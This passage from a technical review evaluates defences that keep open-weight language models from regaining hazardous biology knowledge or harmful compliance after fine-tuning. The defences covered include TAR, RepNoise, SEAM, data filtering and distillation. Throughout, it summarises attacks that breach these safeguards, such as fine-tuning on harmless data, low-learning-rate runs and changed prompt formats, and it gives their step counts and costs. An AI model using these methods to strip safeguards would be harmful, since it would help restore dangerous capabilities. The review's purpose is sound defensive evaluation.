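3. Apply that change to the original model, together with one that preserves its performance on harmless text.

In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is an average over different kinds of attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks the knowledge, L_retain is low when the original works normally, and the two λs set how much each loss counts.

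In step 3, the designers treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, because tracing how each change to the original would alter all 64 steps of the attack would take too much computing. They apply any change that would help the attacked copy directly to the original.

MLAC, the earlier defence by Henderson and colleagues, trains a model to raise the attacker's loss. When TAR's designers tried this on a language model, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but stayed low in later steps. They got better results by making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

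The effect seemed to last far beyond 64 steps. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, while an older unlearning method failed in under 20 steps. A loss of 7 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 1,100 equally likely ones. But an attacker who sees a loss this high knows the run has gone wrong and can start again from the downloaded weights with different settings.

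### From "thousands" of steps to "hundreds"

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed in its August 2024 abstract that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The evidence came from 28 attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some lasting 5,000. After these attacks, the defended model (TAR) averaged 31.3% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The body of the paper reported that the two attacks using LoRA succeeded.

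The ICLR 2025 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to only "hundreds" of steps. It uses 26 attacks, with a default length of 500 steps, and TAR's average score after them is 35.2%. These attacks are evidently a harder test than the earlier version's, even though they are shorter. RMU, the unlearning method released with WMDP, had the same score before the attacks in both versions, but its average afterwards rose from 57.7% to 64.9%.

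TAR's average was about 30 points lower than RMU's, but the strongest attack on TAR reached 68% and the strongest on RMU reached 71%. This small gap is the most important result, because it means an attacker who can choose the attack gains almost as much from either model.

TAR does make that choice harder. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left its score at 30% or below, and the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. An attacker who tried five of the 26 at random would have an 87% chance of including at least one of those eight. TAR therefore adds a few failed runs to the first attacker's search, but doesn't raise the cost for someone who copies the settings that worked.

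TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded on 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score, measured before any attack, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### The contaminated training data

The released model also changed between the two versions of the paper. On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository, that many biology examples had contaminated the dataset meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. TAR had therefore been training the model to keep some of the knowledge it was meant to remove. They released a corrected model, TAR-Bio-v2, and asked people to test it instead.

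The original model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from about 25% to above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the normal chat format and read its written answers. Adding only the beginning-of-text marker to the standard format raised its score from 24.0% to 39.8%. The corrected model stayed between 24% and 28% in all four formats they compared.

The corrected TAR model achieved this partly by becoming worse at biology in general. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity, where lower is better. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4. Many of the corrected model's answers were strings of unrelated words and symbols.

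The damage extended beyond biology:

| Test | Undefended | TAR, first model | TAR, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

TAR's designers measured capability on MMLU, where the loss looks moderate. The corrected model keeps 84% of the undefended model's MMLU score but only 6% of its GSM8K score, so whether it meets a capability floor depends almost entirely on which test is used. The last row shows that making the model unlearn one subject also made it more willing to fulfil other harmful requests.

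### How RepNoise disrupts harmful representations

RepNoise is slightly older than TAR and focuses on harmful answers in general. Its starting point is a weakness in ordinary safety training. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, which more fine-tuning can strip off. RepNoise tries to remove what lies underneath, by training the model to minimise

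L_retain − α × L_forget + β × L_noise.

L_retain keeps the model good at ordinary tasks. Subtracting L_forget makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, and the training applies it at every layer. The coefficients α and β weight the last two terms.

*Representation Noising* limits its claim to "in-distribution" attacks, which use the same kind of harmful data as the defence did. It reports over 90% refusals after an in-distribution attack with 10,000 harmful examples. The attack made one pass through the data in batches of four, or 2,500 steps. The paper also acknowledges that high learning rates could break the defence.

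The TAR paper included RepNoise in its refusal experiment and found an early sign that the defence might be weak. After the five attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded on 74.5% of harmful requests to the RepNoise model. This was no better than the result for the ordinary refusal-trained model, although the two models started from different versions of Llama.

### What Qi and colleagues changed

Qi and colleagues tested the public TAR and RepNoise models using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack each defence was claimed to resist. They made small changes to the original tests.

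| Change | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five random seeds per attack | At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful run nearly matched the undefended model | In each of three attacks, the best run passed 60% on WMDP biology. The designers had reported about 25% for two of them and 45% for the third |
| A widely used training program in place of the designers' own | The model became as harmful as the undefended one, and did so more consistently | Attacks became more stable and more successful |
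| A gentler learning-rate schedule | Not tested | An attack that sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Not tested | Largely broke the safeguard, as the designers had found |
| A different prompt format | Not tested | Exposed knowledge in the first model but not in the corrected one |
| Harmless training data | 100 examples restored most of the harmful answering | Restored most of the accuracy on WMDP biology |

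The seeds mattered because the original tests had hardly any randomness. RepNoise's code fed the attacker's examples to the model in a fixed order. TAR's code was set to shuffle them, but a software library could use a fixed order instead without warning, or override the chosen seed. The published figures for both defences were real results and fell within the range that Qi and colleagues obtained, but each was a single draw from a wide distribution.

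Qi and colleagues found other faults in the RepNoise test. Its attack trained the model on the filler that pads short examples to a common length, and on the requests as well as the answers. About three-quarters of the test questions had also appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence, which could have favoured either the defence or the attack. They therefore repeated the attack with 4,986 new examples and 699 test questions that appeared nowhere else, and found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

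Qi and colleagues breached both RepNoise and TAR by training the models on harmless data. For RepNoise, they used two sets of 100 examples, neither containing a harmful request. One set gave the model a new, obedient persona, and the other consisted of ordinary instructions chosen for their similarity to harmful ones. For TAR, they used the harmless text that the defence had trained the model to remember. None of this data could have taught the models harmful knowledge, so the defences must not have removed it. These results are the most informative about what an attacker needs, because harmful data is the resource most likely to be scarce. Breaching either defence requires no harmful examples.

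The computing was also cheap. Qi and colleagues estimate that their reliable attack on TAR took 8.8 × 10^17 FLOP, the same as the designers' version that sometimes failed. At the H100 speed and price used earlier, that is about 37 minutes and $1.70. The attack on TAR with harmless data took nearly three times as much compute. Each attack on RepNoise with 100 harmless examples took 3 to 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than ten cents. These figures are rough because the measuring tool counts only the main operations.

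Qi and colleagues also object to how TAR's designers averaged their results. Twenty of the 28 original attacks were variants of fine-tuning on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA. The average depends on how many versions of each attack the testers included, so adding ten more unsuccessful variants would have improved TAR's score without making the model any safer.

Qi and colleagues show that attacks of 1,000 steps can defeat TAR, but they report no cost curves, so their study doesn't establish how much earlier the safeguard failed or how much it slowed the attacker. Later relearning runs by Rosati and colleagues, which trained on WMDP questions instead of biology texts, give some idea of both. TAR failed after about 66 steps, roughly four times as many as its undefended base model needed, and RepNoise failed after about 30. Both defences therefore slowed the attacker somewhat, which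 Qi and colleagues had allowed for. They caution against over-reliance on such methods "in their current state" and say that later versions may do better.

### SEAM and the capability floor

SEAM (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025, *Self-Destructive Language Models*) tries to make a successful attack worthless by having harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general abilities. Training adjusts the weights using the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to them alters the loss fastest. SEAM's main training term is the cosine similarity between the gradient for harmful examples (g_a) and the gradient for harmless ones (g_b). This similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and SEAM pushes it towards −1.

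When an attacker takes a small step of size η to get better at harmful answers, the loss on harmless text changes by about

−η × (g_a · g_b).

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. With a similarity of 0.2, the harmless loss falls by 0.02 and the model improves slightly at everything. With a similarity of −0.5, the harmless loss rises by 0.05 and keeps rising with every step as long as the gradients stay opposed.

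A second term makes the model worse at harmful answers to begin with, so the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in the process. A third term trains the model to refuse. When the first term was removed, attacks barely reduced general capability. Removing the second made the collapse in capability milder, and removing the third left the model ruined before any attack.

SEAM barely reduces a model's usefulness to honest users. On Llama-2-7B, the average score on four capability tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and people could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as well as before. SEAM does far better than TAR in both respects.

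For the standard attack, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 harmful examples, 250 steps and five learning rates. They also varied the amount of data, the training algorithm and whether they used LoRA. They counted the model as compromised only if its harmfulness score passed 10% while its capability stayed above 30%, and report that none of these attacks met both conditions.

Some attacks produced high harmfulness scores but uninformative answers, and a test without the capability floor would have counted them as breaches. The 30% floor is also low, close to what guessing would score on some of the tests, so a defence's survival under it is stronger evidence than survival under a floor set at 90% of the original capability.

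One of their own tables nevertheless contains a breach. Wang and colleagues built a version of SEAM using seven of 14 categories of harm, then attacked it with examples from the other seven:

| Attack's learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, capability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Lowest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
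| Second | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Highest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the lowest learning rate, SEAM's harmfulness is 11.7% and its capability 49.7%, which meets both conditions for a compromised model. The breach is small, and the undefended model is more than twice as harmful at that rate. But it occurs under the gentlest attack, where the model hardly self-destructs. SEAM also nearly met both conditions when Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into harmless training data. At the highest proportion of harmful examples they tried, its harmfulness reached 9.5% with its capability intact.

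A patient attacker would therefore choose a low learning rate and train for longer. The 250-step runs cover only the start of such an attack. With more steps, harmfulness might level off just above 10%, or it might keep rising while the model stays capable. A test at a low rate with thousands of steps would help show which happens.

Self-destruction is also a smaller setback for the attacker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues report that a destroyed model is extremely hard to restore, but the attacker doesn't need to restore it, because the original download still works. Each failed attempt costs the attacker one run, or about five cents of computing for 250 steps of four examples on a 7-billion-parameter model. Self-destruction can still be valuable if every setting that makes the model harmful also ruins it, but the protection then comes from the absence of a working setting, which testers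 can establish only by searching hard for one.

The outside evidence comes from attacks that bypass the self-destruct mechanism. Kuo and colleagues point out that defences like TAR and SEAM assume an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour, when the model has already learned much of the knowledge in pretraining. Their successful attacks on SEAM use no fine-tuning, so the model never follows the gradient meant to destroy it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. These results show that SEAM can be breached with zero training steps. They don't test Wang and colleagues' narrower claim about fine-tuning, which no outside team appears to have examined.

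### Safety Anchor

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied much longer attacks than SEAM's designers did. For a few dangerous requests that the original model refuses, their defence records the last set of activations before the model chooses a word. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty whenever the activations for those requests drift from the recorded values.

In Lu and colleagues' main tests, the attack trained the model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, for 20 passes, or roughly 630 steps. A classifier then judged 5.7% of the model's answers to harmful requests as harmful, on average, compared with 70.7% without a defence. Lu and colleagues also plot harmfulness across 50 passes through the data. Their model stayed safe throughout, while the older defences they compared it with failed within ten passes, which fits the rising curves in Zloczower and colleagues'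 experiments.

This is better reporting than most, but the result doesn't apply to open-weight models. The company applies the penalty during fine-tuning, which it runs on its own servers using data the customer supplies. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs their own training and can leave the penalty out.

The experiments that led to the defence are relevant to open weights, though. Lu and colleagues trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to their original values. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the original weights barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. The attack also succeeded in every trial when they restricted training to a tiny random set of directions. So distance from the original weights is a poor measure of an attacker's progress, and a defence that protects only against movement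 in certain directions leaves many others open.

### Gradient Immunity and Gradient Sealing

Two other defences from 2026 try to stop harmful examples from producing a usable gradient. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) insert a layer that computes a cubic function. The slope of x³ is 3x², which is almost zero when x is near zero, so activations in that range pass back almost no training signal. The researchers calibrate the layer so that activations from harmful examples fall in that range. A second component reverses the layer's effect on the model's output, so its answers stay the same.

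Huang and colleagues describe a "partially protected open-weight" release, in which users can train most of the weights but a small safety-critical part must stay unchanged. An ordinary open-weight release can't enforce this, because anyone with the files can change any part of them. Gradient Immunity therefore needs some protection beyond the weights themselves, and the attacker's cost is whatever it takes to get past that protection. No outside team appears to have tested Gradient Immunity, so the only evidence for it comes from its designers.

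In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to stop a model with fully open weights from acquiring a capability it doesn't yet have. They first train a disposable copy on examples of the forbidden material to see which internal units respond. Then, in the original model, they push the inputs of those units far below zero on such material. The units' activation functions are nearly flat there, so little training signal gets through.

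In a preliminary experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues used the disposable copy to predict which units would matter, then blocked learning in the top 10% of them while an attacker trained the model. This reduced the attacker's gain by only 24%, though blocking the same number of units at random reduced it less. The finished defence works differently, and its designers report that it is more resistant than earlier unlearning methods on WMDP and on a set of facts about fictional authors. Here too, there seems to be no independent test.

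Their definition of success is unusually careful because it includes a capability floor. An attack succeeds only if it pushes the forbidden capability above one threshold while keeping ordinary usefulness above another. But the definition sets no training budget for the attacker. A defence must withstand every attack in a chosen class, and unless that class limits training, it includes attacks long enough to rebuild the model.

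It also scores an attack by its average result across datasets and random seeds. Suppose the threshold for success is 60% on a hazardous-knowledge test, and of five runs of an attack, four reach 25% and one reaches 65%. The average is 33%, so the attack counts as a failure, even though one run in five gives the attacker a working model. Results for TAR and RepNoise show that such lucky runs are common enough to matter.

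### What remains of each claim

The last column gives the strongest wording that current evidence supports. "None known" means that no outside tests of a defence are known, not that the defence has failed.

| Defence | Original claim | Largest budget tested | Independent result | Wording that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Safeguards hold after "thousands" of fine-tuning steps (2024), later "hundreds" (2025) | 5,000 steps by its designers, 1,000 by Qi and colleagues | Qi and colleagues: above 60% on WMDP biology in the best of five 1,000-step runs. Rosati and colleagues, in a separate test: past 60% on held-out questions after about 66 steps on average, against about 16 for the undefended base model | "Many fine-tuning settings fail against this model, but attackers who know a good one need only dozens of steps. The model has lost most of its ability in mathematics." |
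| RepNoise | Over 90% refusals after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples | 10,000 examples (2,500 steps) by its designers | About as harmful as the undefended model in the worst of five runs; 100 harmless examples also break it | "This defence slows harmful fine-tuning at low learning rates." |
| SEAM | Fine-tuning leaves the model either harmless or useless | Standard attack of 250 steps on 1,000 examples, by its designers | Answers most harmful requests without any fine-tuning; no outside fine-tuning test known | "In its designers' 250-step tests, most attacks left the model nearly harmless or badly damaged. It does not stop attacks that need no training." |
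| Safety Anchor | Fewer than 10% harmful answers under persistent fine-tuning | 50 passes through the data, by its designers | None known | "In its designers' tests, this protects models that customers fine-tune on the provider's servers." It supports no claim about open weights. |
| Gradient Immunity | Blocks training on harmful examples if a small component stays protected | No budget tested outside the designers' own work | None known | "Its designers report resistance to harmful fine-tuning by attackers who cannot alter the protected component." |
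| Gradient Sealing | Resists learning of forbidden capabilities better than earlier unlearning | No budget tested outside the designers' own work | None known | "Its designers found that attackers gained less from fine-tuning than with earlier unlearning methods." |

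## Testing the claims made for removing knowledge during training

Training on harmless data was enough to break TAR because the hazardous knowledge was still in the model's weights. If the knowledge was never there, an attacker needs suitable data and enough training for the model to learn it. Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining should therefore make a model more expensive to corrupt than training it to withhold the knowledge.

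In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models that behaved alike but had been trained differently. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design, the *oracle*, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a model from random weights to copy the oracle in the same way. They then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps.

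The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the copy that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forbidden skills. Testing only the models' answers before the attack would not have revealed the difference.

### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* tested the idea on much larger models and a more relevant subject. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how much hazardous biology they filtered out.

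The researchers first used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous topics, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flags any training document that contains at least two of them. In a test on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The researchers therefore also trained a small classifier to review flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data.

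The *strong filter* skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. The *weak filter* does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filtering added less than 1% to training compute.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
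|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, without the easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each option scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering barely affected general ability. The first row leaves out 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions because three other language models all answered them correctly from the options alone. In the test for the second row, the models never saw the four options together, so they couldn't compare them. Both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on that test.

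The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of this biology. The researchers had a limited budget, so they trained it only until it passed 50% on the full set of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 72%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model.

### The cost of the longest attack

The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on a collection of 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had assembled for unlearning research. Each attack went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, all at the same learning rate.

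The recovery curves plot accuracy on both versions of the WMDP test against training steps. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than unfiltered models protected by *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. *Deep Ignorance* reports a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which is good evidence that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to restore.

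Each curve averages four runs, so it may hide a more successful run. The researchers also set no breach threshold, so readers have to judge from the curves how much recovery would count as a failure.

By the usual approximation, the longest attack took about

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

That is nearly 20 times as much as the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, but it would still take less than nine hours on one H100 and cost about $24 at the price used earlier. The actual runs took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip. At the H100 price, those 34 GPU-hours would cost about $93.

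Pretraining used 550 billion tokens and the attack used 305 million, a ratio of about 1,800 to 1. An attacker could therefore spend hundreds of times more than the researchers did before training a new model became cheaper.

Data may be the larger expense. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and datasets, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the attack in this experiment used published papers, which an attacker could collect for much less. The high estimate better fits knowledge that nobody has written up in a convenient form.

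### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract accompanied the question, the filtered models did well but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of them stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

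This matters less than it may seem when the attacker already has the document, because they could read it themselves. *Deep Ignorance* makes the same point about search tools. The model helps more when the attacker has the right documents but can't understand or combine them, and filtering does little to prevent that help.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. The researchers examined another team's 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of compliance. They suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a willingness to be offensive or to comply with harmful requests requires no particular facts. If so, filtering can't replace refusal training.

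### A breach after 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their relearning tests. At the highest of their five learning rates, its accuracy on held-out WMDP biology questions rose from 41% to 62% in an average of 126 steps. That was nearly twice as many steps as TAR lasted, but about an eightieth of the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

The two experiments have little in common beyond the model:

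| | *Deep Ignorance* | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP biology questions with answers |
| Batch | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Longest run | About 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Learning rate | One | Five; results for this model at the two highest, which are half and one and a half times the *Deep Ignorance* rate |
| Method | Full fine-tuning and LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
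| Test | WMDP biology without the easily guessed questions, and with options scored separately | 255 held-out questions from the ordinary WMDP biology set |
| Breach threshold | None stated | 60% |
| Reference | The same model without filtering | Llama-3.1-8B |

Comparing step counts understates the difference in effort between the two attacks because their batch sizes differ. The shorter attack used 756 questions in 126 steps. If each question was about 100 tokens long, that is about 76,000 tokens, or roughly 1/4,000 of the text used in the longer attack. The computing would cost less than a cent.

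The learning rate probably explains part of the conflict. At the lower of the two rates, accuracy was still only 48% after 510 steps, so Rosati and colleagues would have recorded no breach if they had stopped there. *Deep Ignorance* used a rate between the two. A higher one might have recovered more from the papers, although the researchers say they tuned their attacks as well as they could.

The attack data is a more likely explanation. A biology paper contains many facts that aren't on the exam, and a model trained on papers has to apply what it learned from prose to multiple-choice questions. The 1,020 questions come from the same exam as the 255 test questions, and the same experts wrote both sets on the same topics. Training on the 1,020 questions could therefore teach the model relevant biology efficiently, but it could also teach the model how to guess the answers.

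Several results in *Deep Ignorance* show how much guessing can raise a score. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the full set right. Three language models given only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. Training the filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their WMDP scores, and the researchers suspect that the false text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

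General practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't seem to raise WMDP scores much. When the researchers trained the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 such questions from other subjects, its score on the harder WMDP questions rose by only two points. But that training could not have taught it the WMDP authors' particular habits, such as how they write wrong answers.

A rough calculation shows how much the easily guessed questions could contribute. They make up 32% of the set, and the strongly filtered model scored about 35% on the rest. If fine-tuning had taught it to answer all the easy questions and nothing else, its total score would be

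0.32 + 0.68 × 0.35 = 0.56.

This is six points below the 62% that Rosati and colleagues measured. But the gap is only about two standard errors on a test of 255 questions, and the remaining questions may also contain patterns a model can learn. The model probably learned some biology, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

The 60% threshold is again higher than the undefended model's score, since the unfiltered version gets only 53% on the full set. A threshold of 53% would have better measured how long the filter's effect lasted.

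The published results don't include the same attack on the unfiltered version, which would be the most useful comparison. Llama-3.1-8B broke in ten steps at the highest rate, so using it as the baseline would give a cost multiplier of about 13. That figure combines the effect of filtering with that of Llama's much greater knowledge of biology. If the unfiltered version needed 100 steps to reach 60%, the multiplier from filtering alone would be only about 1.3.

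Even within the later experiment, the 510-step run at the lower learning rate and the 126-step run at the higher rate ended 14 points apart, although their cumulative learning rates were similar after allowing for warmup and the gradual decline in the rate. The gap may arise because larger updates change the model in a different way, but nobody appears to have tested this.

A fairly small experiment could settle most of these questions. Testers would attack the filtered and unfiltered models with both the papers and the exam questions, at several learning rates. They would test each resulting model on the full exam, on the questions that are hard to guess, and with the question text hidden. If accuracy rose just as much with the question text hidden, the attack would have mainly taught the model to guess.

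Until then, the two results support different claims. Two passes through a large collection of relevant papers, at one learning rate, did not undo the filtering as fully as fine-tuning undid earlier defences. Training on about 760 exam questions raised the filtered model's exam score above the unfiltered model's. The claim "withstands 10,000 steps" is too broad because it doesn't specify the training data, which seems to matter far more here than the number of steps.

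### Buying robustness through distillation

*Deep Ignorance* needed a new pretraining run for each filtered model. Developers who already have a model may prefer to use distillation to approximate the effect of filtering. Lee and colleagues first made a teacher model unlearn a skill, then trained a student with random weights to reproduce its outputs. The student relearned the skill much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

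Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. When α is 0, nothing changes. When α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights. In the main experiments, repair continued until the student had recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on permitted tasks or had gone through the pretraining data once.

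Lee and colleagues measure robustness on a scale between ordinary unlearning and perfect data filtering:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned).

P is performance on the forbidden task after a relearning attack. Suppose P, measured as accuracy, is 60% for the unlearned model, 20% for the filtered model and 28% for the UNDO model. UNDO's robustness is then (28 − 60) / (20 − 60) = 0.8, so it provides four-fifths of the benefit of filtering.

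More damage made the model more robust but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

This scale doesn't measure an attacker's cost. A score of 1 means the model resisted the tested attacks as well as a filtered model, and those attacks lasted up to 500 steps in the language and arithmetic experiments. Those experiments used small models and made the forbidden material a large part of the training data, so the 60% to 80% figure may not apply to a commercial model.

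UNDO could also be expensive for the defender. One pretraining run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 GPU-hours. If the same fractions held at that size, UNDO would take 9,400 to 12,500 GPU-hours, or $26,000 to $34,000 at the earlier price. A developer who is about to pretrain a new model could filter its data for far less. UNDO is more attractive to developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, because they would pay for most of the work anyway.

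In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B, with a fairly low α of 0.25. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in all the configurations they tried, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers think they stopped the repair too early, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining.

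### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on labels, and any hazardous document that the filter misses goes into training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to reduce the harm from such mistakes by confining the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model that they can delete afterwards.

One method of removing knowledge during training reserves a few units in every layer for the forbidden subject. When the model trains on text labelled as forbidden, only the reserved weights change. On some of the text labelled as safe, the method switches the reserved units off so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

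Unlabelled examples of the forbidden subject also mostly update the reserved weights, because those weights have already specialised in it. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under a million tokens of it.

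Their main experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

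| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used | Share of the biology in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Confining and deleting | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

The last column is calculated from the size of the dataset, which has 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them biology. To recover, the filtered models needed nearly two-thirds as much biology text as all of Wikipedia contained. That is close to learning the subject again, whereas the RMU model needed only enough text to restore what it had already learned.

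The new method raised the attacker's cost to seven times that of RMU. It didn't raise the cost above that of the strict filter, but it let the model keep more of its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. The developer needs 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general ability, though. The models were too small for a useful WMDP score, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted biology text. They expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when an attacker puts the information in the prompt.

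### Filtering as a loss of compute

A filter can also remove parts of documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models to lack medical knowledge while keeping related biology. If a news article about farming mentions a disease in one sentence, a document-level filter must either drop the whole article or keep that sentence, but a token-level filter can remove just the medical words.

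The experiments tested two ways to keep a model from learning medical knowledge during training. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model doesn't read them either. After this training, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and lost little performance elsewhere.

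Rathi and Radford express the effect as a *compute slowdown*, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, removing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, while removing whole documents gave about 30. The slowdown grew with model size.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the largest took roughly 870 times as much compute as the smallest. Estimating a 7,000-fold slowdown therefore requires extrapolating the unfiltered curve well below the smallest model.

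The slowdown compares whole training runs on general web text, only part of which is medical, so it is also not the attacker's cost multiplier. An attacker starts with a model that already understands English and much of biology, and can train it only on medical text. When Rathi and Radford ran this attack, choosing the fastest learning rate for each model, the gap was much smaller. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the largest token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as one protected by RMU. The loss-masking model needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtering model only one and a half times as many.

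The comparison uses RMU because the unfiltered model already meets the target. Since the RMU model recovered quickly, multiplying the attacker's cost by 13 may still leave it low. Document filtering also did much worse compared with RMU here than in the Wikipedia experiment, where it multiplied the cost by about seven. The subjects, filters and model sizes all differ, so neither factor reliably predicts the result for another model.

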